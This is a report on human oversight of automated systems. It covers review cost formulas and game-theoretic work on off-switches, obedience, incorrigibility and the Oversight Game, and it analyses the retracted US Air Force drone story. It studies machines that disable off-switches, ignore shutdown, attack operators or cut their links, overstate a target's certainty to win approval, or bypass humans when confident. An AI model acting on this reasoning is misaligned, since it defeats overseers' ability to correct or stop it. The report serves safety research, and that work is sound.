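# Human oversight in automated decision systems: safety property or cost

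## What the human in an automated system is for, and what that human costs

Human oversight of an automated system means that at least one person monitors what the system does and has the authority to correct or stop it. Banks, hospitals, armies, benefit agencies and software companies keep people in this role. Some researchers and practitioners see that person as part of what makes the system safe, while others see a source of delay, expense and new mistakes that should be removed wherever the machine does better alone.

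When a bank's software marks a loan application for refusal, the bank can involve a person at several points. A loan officer may have to sign the refusal before the letter goes out. A supervisor may watch refusals go out and have the power to pull one back. An appeals officer may reopen the file a month later, after the applicant complains. Someone on the credit committee also chose, in advance, the score below which the software refuses. A developer has much the same options when a coding agent (a program that writes software and runs commands on the developer's behalf) proposes to delete a directory. However, reviewing the deletion the next morning does little if the files had no backup, whereas a bank can reverse a refusal on appeal.

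### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop, such as the loan officer with the pen, must approve a decision before it takes effect. A human on the loop, such as the supervisor, watches a system act by itself and can step in. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare the person in the loop to a gate, because no decision comes out without them, and the person on the loop to a switch, because they can redirect a process that runs without them.

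The difference between requiring a human's approval and allowing a veto is easy to miss, because older scales of automation treat it as one small step among many. Baum and Laux point to a well-known scale on which, at level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. If a loan officer is at lunch, no decisions go out at level 5, but at level 6 they all do once the time limit passes.

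Neither term implies that the person is paying attention. A mandatory signature is still a gate even if the officer signs without reading. *Humanwashing* (2026) finds what may be one of the earliest such loops in an engineering diagram by Sheridan and colleagues. It distinguishes loops that give a person control from loops that only keep the person informed. Someone in an information loop expects to do nothing on a normal day.

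One person can also hold several of these positions at once. In Baum and Laux's example, a car needs its driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes, but can influence emergency braking only in advance, such as by adjusting how sensitive the brakes are.

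Timing matters as much as position. The European Data Protection Supervisor, in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), considers real-time oversight the most consequential because the operator can still act before the output takes effect. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) nevertheless predicts a shift towards periodic review and rules set in advance, because those scale to highly autonomous systems. Real-time oversight therefore protects the individual applicant best but is the hardest to sustain as volume grows.

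### What the person is for

People who say "keep a human in the loop" can want quite different things. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that a regulator might want the person to play, and notes that not all of them aim at accuracy. Five purposes account for most of these roles.

The most obvious role for the human is catching errors, as when an officer notices that the software misread an applicant's income. Supplying knowledge the software lacks looks similar but requires something different. Crootof and colleagues imagine a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The estimate is sound for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. The physician can correct it without being a better statistician than the program, because she knows about the refusal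 and the program doesn't.

A person may also be in the system to bear responsibility. Crootof and colleagues accept that this can be legitimate when the person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision, though these conditions are hard to meet.

A human in the system can also give people a hearing. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, argues that people want humans in decisions because they want to understand, question and argue with whoever decides. An applicant could value that conversation even if it never changed an outcome. Clyde doubts that the usual reviewer provides it, because a content moderator ticking boxes under a company's policy has no authority to argue about the policy.

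The human's last purpose is to stop the system when it malfunctions, which requires real authority. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to EDPS, the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

Evidence about one purpose doesn't settle the others. An experiment might show that loan officers catch almost no wrongful refusals. That would be a strong reason to stop relying on them for accuracy, but it would leave open whether a refused applicant is owed a conversation. It would also provide little evidence about whether someone could shut the system down if it started refusing everyone. Similarly, applicants' satisfaction with their hearings isn't evidence that the bank now refuses fewer creditworthy people.

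The purpose of the oversight also determines whom to hire. Dinstein and Kim, two executives at the insurance broker Marsh McLennan writing for the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, observe that accuracy requires someone who knows the subject matter, and legal compliance someone who knows the rules. Sometimes no reviewer is needed, as with a chatbot that helps people find a form on a website. Users can fix its errors with another click, and having a person check each answer would cancel the gain from using it.

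### The two positions

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as a control and safety layer, and measure its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), led by Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, states the safety view most forcefully. It examines values including accuracy, privacy, security and safety, and concludes that risks to people rise as users cede control to an agent. It cites a night in 1980 when American warning computers falsely indicated more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and people found the mistake by comparing one warning system against another.

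By "fully autonomous" they mean a system that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance, which is narrower than the title may suggest. They accept semi-autonomous systems in which people keep some control. A later paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), probably makes the better argument for a person on duty. Developers build agents to handle tasks nobody spelled out, so no tester can list every sequence of actions in advance. Checking finished outputs misses errors made along the way, so somebody has to judge while the agent is running.

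Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, also held the cost view. He objected to what he called noise in human judgment. Fifty insurance underwriters given the same file will handle it in different ways, while a program given the same file twice returns the same answer. In a 2018 conversation reported in Relihan's *Should algorithms be in the driver's seat?*, Kahneman said, "You can combine humans and machines, provided that machines have the last word." He argued that people allowed to override an algorithm do so too often, based on impressions that are themselves biased and noisy. Even if some of their overrides are right, they can still make the whole system worse.

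According to Social Science Space's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* (2021), Kahneman thought AI was not ready for many domains that require judgment, and expected machines to replace human judgment only where people could structure the problem and had enough data. He also wanted a person to be able to step in during emergencies. In his example, a bank employee who notices that the software has approved a loan for someone with a past arrest for fraud should be able to intervene. He thought such cases were rare.

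Both sides want a person who can shut the system down. They disagree about ordinary cases, and about whether a person who does nothing in those cases will be any use in an emergency. Here Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi have a real objection to Kahneman's fail-safe, which they take from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "irony of automation". The more the machine handles, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is unprepared when a rare emergency comes. The objection also complicates a simple reading of the safety view, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi themselves insist that the presence of an overseer does not make oversight reliable.

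As automated systems produce more output, reviewing it carefully takes more work. Clyde notes that if a firm had enough workers to review every automated decision properly, those workers could have made the decisions themselves. Programmers already face this problem. *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* describes people who inspect each generated line as a bottleneck, since agents write code faster than anyone can read it. A developer writing in Adventures in Nodeland agrees that review is now the bottleneck, but wants to preserve the reviewer's role by getting better at reviewing.

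### An accounting of review

A small formula helps show where the disagreement lies. Suppose a coding agent proposes a command. With probability p, the command is harmful and causes a loss L if it runs. Otherwise, running it produces a gain G. A blocked command is worth zero. The reviewer blocks a share h of harmful commands (the catch rate) and a share f of good ones (the false block rate). Each review costs c in time, money and delay.

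Without review, the expected value of a proposal is (1−p)G − pL. With review it becomes (1−p)(1−f)G − p(1−h)L − c. Subtract one from the other, and what review adds is

**pLh − (1−p)Gf − c**

The numbers below are this report's own illustration, not measurements of a real system. If p = 0.4 and L = G = 10, an unreviewed proposal is worth 2 on average.

| Reviewer | h | f | Value added before the cost c |
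|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Catches a tenth, blocks nothing good | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Blocks a tenth of everything | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Catches half, wrongly blocks a fifth | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The perfect reviewer adds the full 4 if review costs nothing. The reviewer who catches a tenth of harmful commands is worth having only if a review costs less than 0.4. The reviewer who blocks commands at random does damage even if review costs nothing.

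If c is zero, review is worthwhile only if h/f exceeds (1−p)G/(pL). In the example, the required ratio is 1.5. If the agent improves until only one command in a hundred is harmful, and L still equals G, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely to stop a harmful command as a good one, which illustrates Kahneman's worry. If L is instead twenty times G, the required ratio drops to about 5, so the case for the safety view is stronger.

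*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads figures off financial documents. Review has the lower expected loss only when the probability that the software is correct is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the probability that an error remains after review. If r is 0.05 and a review costs a tenth as much as an error (again, illustrative values), a person should check only readings that are less than 85 percent likely to be correct. Losses differ between kinds of field, so using a single confidence threshold for all of them would be a mistake.

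The terms are hard to measure, and the catch rate is the one people most often assume without measuring it. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study of environmental AI, simulated reviewers with different levels of accuracy. The automated system alone was right 92.7 percent of the time. Referring doubtful cases to a reviewer with 95 percent accuracy raised that to 93.6 percent, while referring them to a reviewer with 90 percent accuracy lowered it to 91.3 percent, because the model was already right on about 93 percent of the cases it referred.

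A person's h is not fixed either. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information shows it is wrong, lowers it. False reassurance does too, at least in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), where the reviewer was a language model. When the model was told that 3 percent of drafts had defects, though the true figure was 30 percent, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. It never skipped the lookup when told the true figure. The misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes of work downstream. People may behave differently, but selling a system as nearly flawless also changes its reviewers' incentives.

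Many organisations hope experience will show them when they can reduce human review. One practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) wanted humans in the loop at the start, and then to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. *Counting the Bandages* gives a rule for how much experience is enough. If skipping review is acceptable below an error rate q, the rule requires roughly 3/q audits without an error first. For an error rate of 2 percent, that means about 150 clean audits, which a busy office could complete in a week.

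### Costs and values without a term in the formula

Before anyone can fill in L, someone has to decide whose losses count. When a bank wrongly refuses a loan, it loses the profit on that loan, but the applicant may lose a house. A bank that counts only its own losses will conclude, without any error in its arithmetic, that review is a poor investment.

Comparing the performance of humans and software leaves out dignity. Crootof and colleagues report the argument that a consequential decision made by software alone treats a person as an object, whatever the decision is. A Jotwell review of work by Brennan-Marquez and Henderson describes a related argument, based on the rule of law, that whoever dispenses justice should also be liable to face it. Software can't be refused a loan or sent to prison. Someone who accepts this argument would still object to software that scored higher than a human.

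Accountability is hard to price because a firm can appear accountable at little expense. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for a person who absorbs the blame for outcomes they had no power to change. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise warns of scapegoating, since these arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and such a legal duty can make it worthwhile for a firm to employ even an ineffective reviewer.

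The formula represents a rare, enormous loss as a tiny p multiplied by a huge L, but the product is close to meaningless when nobody knows p. By the 3/q rule, showing that a catastrophic error happens less than once in a million decisions would take about three million clean audits, which no one could run for nuclear alerts. An average over many decisions is also a poor guide to a loss that would prevent any later ones. For such losses, the case for keeping a person in the system rests on judgment about what could go wrong, and the accounting can do little more than show how much depends on that judgment.

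## Theory: when a machine does better by deferring to a human

The review formula gives designers the value of adding a reviewer to a system that would otherwise act alone. Game theorists have studied what happens when the machine itself chooses whether to involve a human. If it can either act or wait for a human decision, and picks whichever scores better on its objective, then under some conditions it will wait without anyone forcing it to.

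*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) worked out the basic conditions under which a machine does better by deferring to a human. It addresses a problem with Alan Turing's suggestion, in a 1951 radio talk, that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". A machine that is off can't pursue its objective, so a machine built to pursue almost any objective may have a reason to disable its switch.

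### The off-switch game

The game has a human, a machine and one proposed action, such as a command that a coding agent wants to run. The action is worth U to the human, and U may be positive or negative. The human knows U. The machine has only a probability distribution over it, but its objective is to make the human's payoff as large as possible. The machine moves first and has three options:

- It acts at once, bypassing the human. The payoff is U.
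- It switches itself off. The payoff is 0.
- It tells the human what it proposes and waits. The human either lets the action go ahead, for a payoff of U, or switches the machine off, for a payoff of 0.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a later paper on the same game, lists the game's premises: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

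Assume first that the human is rational, which here means only that she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting then pays U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, so its expected value is E[max(U,0)]. A machine that doesn't wait has to make one choice for all cases. Acting is worth E[U] on average and switching off is worth 0, so the best it can do alone is max(E[U],0). The value of waiting is the difference:

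**Δ = E[max(U,0)] − max(E[U],0)**

This cannot be negative. For every value of U, max(U,0) is at least as large as both U and 0. Its average, E[max(U,0)], is therefore at least as large as the larger of E[U] and 0.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6, because the human lets the good action through and stops the bad one. Δ is therefore 6 − 2 = 4, the same value that a perfect, free reviewer added in the review formula with these numbers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that Δ always equals the smaller of the expected gain from good actions (here 6) and the expected harm from bad ones (here 4). If the action can only be good or can only be bad, one of these is zero, so deferring to the human adds no value.

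Waiting lets the machine learn whether U is positive before it commits itself, but this information requires a delay and some of the human's time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their theorem is an exact analogue of the standard result in decision theory that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

The human's choice is informative only because it depends on U. If lightning instead shut the machine down with some fixed probability, waiting for it would be worth a fraction of E[U], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. A machine that models its operator this way assigns overrides no corrective value, so it gains nothing by waiting and usually loses something.

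### What shrinks the incentive

In the table, the stakes stay at +10 and −10, while the probability that the machine's proposal is good varies. The last column drops the assumption that the human is rational and shows the error rate at which waiting for her stops being worthwhile, if she misjudges good and bad proposals equally often.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting, rational human | Δ | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
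|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

With equal stakes, waiting helps only if the human errs less often than the machine's proposals are bad. Δ is also the most the machine should give up to get an answer. If asking takes time and attention worth 1, a machine that is 60 percent sure should still ask, while one that is 99 percent sure should go ahead. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, credit Freedman and Gleave with showing that the original result depends on human feedback being free. The table suggests why, since a sufficiently confident machine does better by acting whenever feedback is not free.

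A machine that is certain of U should wait only for a perfectly rational human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear, and the toddler can't judge whether something has gone wrong, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

Real people make more mistakes when little is at stake, and the game can represent this too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a higher β means a less reliable human. If β is 5, she wrongly allows an action worth −10 about 12 percent of the time, and an action worth −1 about 45 percent of the time. When the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the value of waiting becomes

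**Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C)**

Here π′(U) is how steeply the human's probability of allowing the action rises as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the probability that she reverses the machine's best guess. The first term is the machine's uncertainty multiplied by the human's discernment. The second is the expected loss from her reversals if they were random. If the human is as likely to allow bad actions as good ones, the first term is zero, and any machine that favors either acting or not acting does worse by deferring to her.

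A machine can be too uncertain to be useful, because if it has no idea what its user wants, it can't pick a sensible action to propose. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the game's value was highest when the machine's uncertainty matched what its evidence justified. Raising uncertainty beyond that level strengthened the incentive to wait but reduced the value, and the reduction was sharper when the machine had more actions to choose from. Keeping a machine deferential is therefore likely to sacrifice more value when its job is more complicated.

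The same paper acknowledges a further limitation, which is that the human is the machine's only source of information about U. If the machine could learn about U some other way, it might do better to disable the switch, gather that information, and then decide for itself. The machine therefore has an incentive to wait only while the human knows something that it can't learn more easily elsewhere.

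### When obedience loses value

In the off-switch game, the human rules on a single proposal. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), she issues a series of orders, and the machine decides each time whether to obey. She knows what she values but sometimes orders the wrong thing. The machine uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people value from what they do. The paper defines obedience as the probability that the machine follows an order, and the "autonomy advantage" as the expected extra reward compared with always following orders.

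If a machine has a correct model of the human, acting on its best estimate of her preferences does at least as well on average as always obeying her. Always obeying is optimal only if she is rational, because an obedient machine repeats her mistakes even when earlier orders suggest she wants something else. The less rational she is, the larger the advantage of acting on the estimate eventually becomes, but it also takes longer to appear because her orders are noisier evidence of her preferences. Milli and colleagues think a self-driving car should give way to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches on manual mode by accident.

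This is a mathematical version of Kahneman's objection to overrides, but it holds only if the machine's model of the human is right. Suppose a delivery robot's model of its owner includes speed and price but leaves out noise. The owner orders it to take a slow, expensive route because the fast one passes a nursery at nap time. No combination of preferences for speed and price makes that route best, so the robot will never follow the order. Milli and colleagues prove that, in general, a machine of this kind never executes an order that would not be best under any preferences its model allows.

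In simulations, machines chose among ten actions for a human who cared about ten features of each action. Machines whose models lacked some of these features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than a machine that followed every order. Machines whose models included irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the machine that followed every order. A designer who is unsure what the user cares about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

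How the machine estimates the human's preferences also matters. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the preferences that make her observed orders most probable. In theory it is inferior to the optimal Bayesian method, which also weighs prior beliefs. But if the human is noisily rational, as described above, a machine using maximum likelihood follows her first order whenever any other preference-inferring machine would. Its choices also stay the same if the designer misjudges how error-prone she is, while the Bayesian machine's choices can change.

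Milli and colleagues use this property to build a test for a bad model. The machine obeys its first ten orders regardless. For each one, it works out which preferences would best explain that order alone, then checks whether those preferences would make the order the best choice. A good model should pass nearly every time. If the model fails more often, it probably lacks a feature the human cares about, so the machine keeps obeying. In the simulations, machines with this test did better than those without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were. Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

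### Errors the machine does not know about

A machine can be uncertain about what the human wants and still be sure of something false. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, builds an example around a single programming mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.)

The machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 or −50, depending on which of two equally likely sets of preferences the human has. The machine doesn't know which set she has, and would normally learn this from her order. But there is a 10 percent chance that a programmer made a sign error, so that the machine scores the −50 outcome as +54. Under the faulty formula, the risky action scores best for both sets of preferences, so the machine takes it whatever the human orders. The disaster happens 5 percent of the time and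 contributes −2.5 to the expected value. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the game has a negative expected value however well the human plays.

Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty machine ignores it for the same reason. With these payoffs, the first game would be worth playing if sign errors were rarer than about 6 percent, so the overall loss depends on Carey's choice of numbers, although the faulty machine would ignore orders with other numbers too. The theorems of Hadfield-Menell and Milli assume that the machine's beliefs about the human's preferences are correct given the evidence. Here they aren't, and more evidence won't correct them, because the mistake is in a formula that the machine treats as certain.

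Carey then considers a machine that a programmer has hard-coded to shut down on command. The human can now order the safe action first and shutdown second. A working machine yields 1 and a faulty one yields 0, for an expected value of 0.9. This protection disappears if the faulty machine can avoid the situations in which the shutdown button works.

Two obvious repairs also fail. Giving the machine a large reward for shutting down makes a working machine shut down too, so the human gets nothing. The second repair gives it exactly the reward it would have expected from carrying on, so that it has no reason to prefer either option. A faulty machine then accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would reduce its reward even slightly, but avoids the button if doing so would increase its reward even slightly. Carey thinks a small gain is as realistic as a small loss, since the machine might use the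 button's parts or computing resources for something else.

Even Milli and colleagues' test can miss an error of this kind. Carey imagines a machine whose software treats a good action and a bad one as the same. The human always chooses the good action, so the machine gets a perfect score for predicting her choices and passes the test, but it then performs the bad action indefinitely. If the good action were shutdown, the machine would never shut down.

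Carey does not estimate how common such errors are, and one contrived game can't establish that. The example does show that an incentive to defer is a poor substitute for a shutdown mechanism, which is meant for cases where the designers got something else wrong. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that can override the rest of the system. The machine should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even when its objective is wrong.

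A machine may not need to be uncertain about its objective to accept shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Thornley's proposal for agents that have incomplete preferences and would be neutral between longer and shorter runs.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the human has all the relevant knowledge. Garber and colleagues drop that assumption but keep the other favourable ones: the human is rational, feedback is free, and both players receive the same payoff. They find that the machine should still sometimes act without asking.

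In their example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code that works on just one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
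|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0 the average payoff is −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is +2, so she agrees. The expected payoff over both versions is 1.

The assistant does better if it runs legacy code immediately and waits only when the code is modern. Legacy code earns +3 or −1. When the code is modern, the person refuses on version 1.0, avoiding the crash, and agrees on version 2.0 for +5. The average over the four cases is 7/4. Because the person knows that the assistant asks only about modern code, she can infer from a request that the code is modern, which she could not do if the assistant asked every time.

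Garber and colleagues prove two limiting cases. If the human knows everything the machine knows, the machine can always wait without losing anything. If the machine knows everything the human knows, it never needs to wait. But informing the human better does not always move the machine towards waiting.

The paper shows this with a variant that has three equally likely versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two types of code. Type A is worth +1, −2 and +3 on the three versions, and type B is worth −5, +3 and +3. At first the person sees only the first digit of her version number. The assistant does best by waiting every time, which earns 1 on average. If it ran type A without asking, the average would fall to 5/6.

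Now suppose she can see the full version number. Always waiting earns 7/6, but running type A immediately and asking only about type B earns 4/3. She can now distinguish the one disastrous combination, type B on version 1.0, from the good uses of type B, but only if she knows that she is looking at type B. The assistant therefore has to stop asking about type A, so her extra information improves the outcome while making the assistant defer less.

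Communication has similar effects. If the assistant can describe everything it has observed, it can always defer. But when communication is limited, allowing one more message can change the best plan from always deferring to almost never deferring.

These plans maximise the payoff that both players share, but Garber and colleagues argue that a payoff function may leave out part of what the person cares about. A machine that bypasses her to maximise the function may then be acting against her wider interests, and she has lost the chance to object. Garber and colleagues leave open whether their examples are typical of real systems.

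### The Oversight Game

All these models address when a machine should defer to a human, but a working system also needs a rule for when the human should check the machine. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models both decisions together, over many steps instead of one.

Overman and Bayati start with a trained agent, leave it unchanged, and add a control layer with two players, an AI and a human. At each step the agent proposes an action. The AI player chooses either to play (go ahead) or to ask, and at the same moment the human chooses either to trust or to oversee. If the AI asks and the human oversees, the human can keep the action, replace it or shut the system down. Otherwise the action goes ahead, even if the human chose to oversee. They chose this rule to represent settings where forced intervention is too costly or not feasible, and it makes safety depend on the AI choosing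 to ask.

Under the first theorem, if an AI player switches from asking to playing in some situation and is no worse off, the human is no worse off either. The second theorem assumes that both players have the same reward and that some safe way of playing exists. One of the safe ways of playing then has the lowest cost of oversight, and neither player can lower that cost by changing strategy alone without making the system unsafe.

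These guarantees depend on several conditions that the designer has to meet. The first theorem requires the players' incentives to share a "potential", a single function that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. It also requires what Overman and Bayati call the ask-burden assumption, that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked more often. This could exclude someone who values being consulted for its own sake, or who stays in practice by answering.

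The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two players an identical reward. Overman and Bayati's version includes a small penalty for asking, another for overseeing, and a large one for any unsafe action. The large penalty must outweigh any gain from avoiding oversight, so the designer must be able to say in advance which actions are unsafe. With identical rewards, anything that benefits one player benefits the other by definition, so the first theorem is nearly a tautology and almost all of the difficulty lies in writing the reward.

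The guarantee also weakens quickly when the rewards differ. Overman and Bayati show that if each player's reward departs from the shared one by at most κ per step, a switch that benefits the AI can lower the human's total discounted reward by up to 4κ/(1−γ), where γ is the weight on each step's reward relative to the previous step's. If κ is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the bound is 40, compared with a penalty of 50 for an unsafe step in their first experiment.

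A follow-up, *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), gives each player private information and breaks down how asking a question changes the total payoff. If the AI asks and the human trusts it, the payoff falls by the penalty for asking. If she oversees, the payoff changes by the value of her correction minus the penalties for asking and overseeing. In the version where she can only allow a proposal or shut it down, asking about low-risk proposals as well as risky ones lowers the total payoff, because the extra questions carry penalties and she may shut down a good proposal.

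Overman and Bayati first tested their game on a grid. They trained an agent to cross it, then placed lava in three spots on its route. The simulated human could recognise danger but didn't know the way, and corrected the agent by picking a random safe move. During training, violations fell from about 15 percent to zero, while the rates at which the agent asked and the human oversaw fell from about half of all steps to 28.2 percent.

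The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant operates tools such as email, payments or a smart lock, with instructions that leave out something important. In one, a user asks the assistant to place a first trade on Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, without saying how much to trade or whether to buy or sell. Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the AI player and one as the human, and tested them on 30 scenarios held back from training. Over ten training runs, the AI player asked in an average of 99.4 percent of risky situations and 3.9 percent of safe ones. The model playing the human oversaw in 99.8 percent of risky situations and 2.7 percent of safe ones.

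The two models learned when asking was worthwhile. However, the scenarios guarantee a safe next step whenever the AI asks and the human oversees at a risky point, so the simulated reviewer catches every risky step it reviews by design. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real human overseers to future work. If a person missed half the risky trades, asking would help less, and the AI player would have reason to ask less often if the penalty for asking stayed the same.

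## Theory: how a goal can turn the operator into an obstacle

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulation in which a drone killed its operator. The drone's task was to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a person had the final say on each strike. According to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*, Hamilton said the drone earned points for destroying sites and attacked the operator "because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". He said the trainers then took points away for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

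None of this happened, even in simulation. On June 2 the conference's host, the Royal Aeronautical Society, published a correction in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and called the story a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson also denied the story in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023). Full Fact could not find the source of the thought experiment. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, rated the claim false for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Hamilton maintained that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome is plausible.

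The story is therefore not evidence about real drones, but anyone can check its argument about scoring. The War Zone asked how a drone that needed permission for a lethal strike could fire on its operator, and why the designers would subtract points for such an attack instead of making it impossible. The story is consistent only if the drone needs the operator's approval to strike missile sites but not to fire at other things.

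### The operator's value in points

Suppose each strike earns the drone 10 points. The operator forbids 40 percent of the strikes the drone proposes, and is right every time. To the designer, a right strike is worth 10 and a wrong one is worth minus 10. These numbers are illustrative, like those in the review formula.

| | Without the operator | With the operator | Operator's value per decision |
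|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's payoff | 6 − 4 = 2 | 6 | +4 |
| Drone's score | 10 | 6 | −4 |

The designer gains 4 per decision from the operator, the same amount the perfect reviewer added in the review formula. The operator lowers the drone's score by 4 per decision, because the score counts the points from a wrong strike but omits the harm. The more wrong strikes the operator catches, the more the score falls. An operator who caught only half of them would lower it by 2 per decision, and one who approved everything would leave it unchanged.

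If the score subtracted 10 for each wrong strike, the rows would match. A drone that couldn't tell right strikes from wrong ones would then score higher by waiting for the operator, as in the off-switch game. But designers often keep an operator because they can't write down in advance which strikes are wrong.

Suppose the designers subtract 100 points for killing the operator. Removing the operator gains 4 points per decision, so the penalty is large enough for a mission of up to 25 decisions but too small for a longer one. A penalty of a million points would fix that, but it wouldn't protect the tower. If the designers also penalise destroying the tower, the drone can still fly behind a ridge that blocks the radio, or fire before the reply arrives. Each penalty discourages one method, but the drone can still gain the 4 points per decision by any method the designers didn't think of.

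Destroying the tower raises the drone's score only if the drone may fire without a reply from the operator. If it needs explicit approval for each strike, cutting the link reduces its score from 6 to 0. A human in the loop is therefore harder to bypass this way than a human on the loop. But the drone could still raise its score by getting more approvals, for example by describing a doubtful target as certain.

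### When overrides count as a cost

*The Veto Variable*, the single-author preprint that Aaron Kingsley Clark wrote in August 2026, generalises the argument beyond drones. Let X* be how much of its goal an agent would expect to achieve if nobody ever overrode it. Let v be the probability of an override and L the average loss when one happens. The agent then expects to achieve

**X* − vL**

which falls as v rises. In the drone example, X* is 10 points per decision, v is 0.4 and L is 10.

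Clark concedes that the claim is nearly true by definition once its conditions are met, so most of its content is in those conditions. The goal must take time to achieve and require the agent to keep running, with the same goal, until it is done. An agent that can start an irreversible process and then switch off has little to lose from a later override. The goal must also not depend on humans continuing to exist and do well.

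The most demanding condition is that the agent gives overrides no corrective value. An agent that is certain of its goal may still fail this condition, because it could know that it makes mistakes and expect its operator to catch some of them. Overrides would then help it on average, and vL would be negative.

Clark also holds fixed the typical severity of an override and everything else that people provide. Otherwise, the expected loss could fall even as overrides become more frequent. For example, if cautious new supervisors make small corrections, so that v rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and L falls from 50 to 10, the expected loss drops from 5 to 3.

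Even where all the conditions hold, the agent has an incentive to reduce overrides only if it can take some action that does so and gains more than it loses by taking it. The formula therefore doesn't predict sabotage. A drone that can't reach the tower or influence the operator scores 6. Clark accepts that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to make a prediction, and that people dispute how often real systems meet the conditions.

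The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a related result about shutdown in 2024. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes the setting, in which an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to press it itself. The agent reliably tries to prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and reliably tries to press the button if it prefers what it expects afterward. According to Clark, Thornley's theorems also cover cases where the agent must give something up to interfere with the button, and more patient agents will give up more to do it.

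The theorem rests on six assumptions. Most are standard requirements of consistent choice. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Thorstad focuses on the assumption that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only what happens afterwards.

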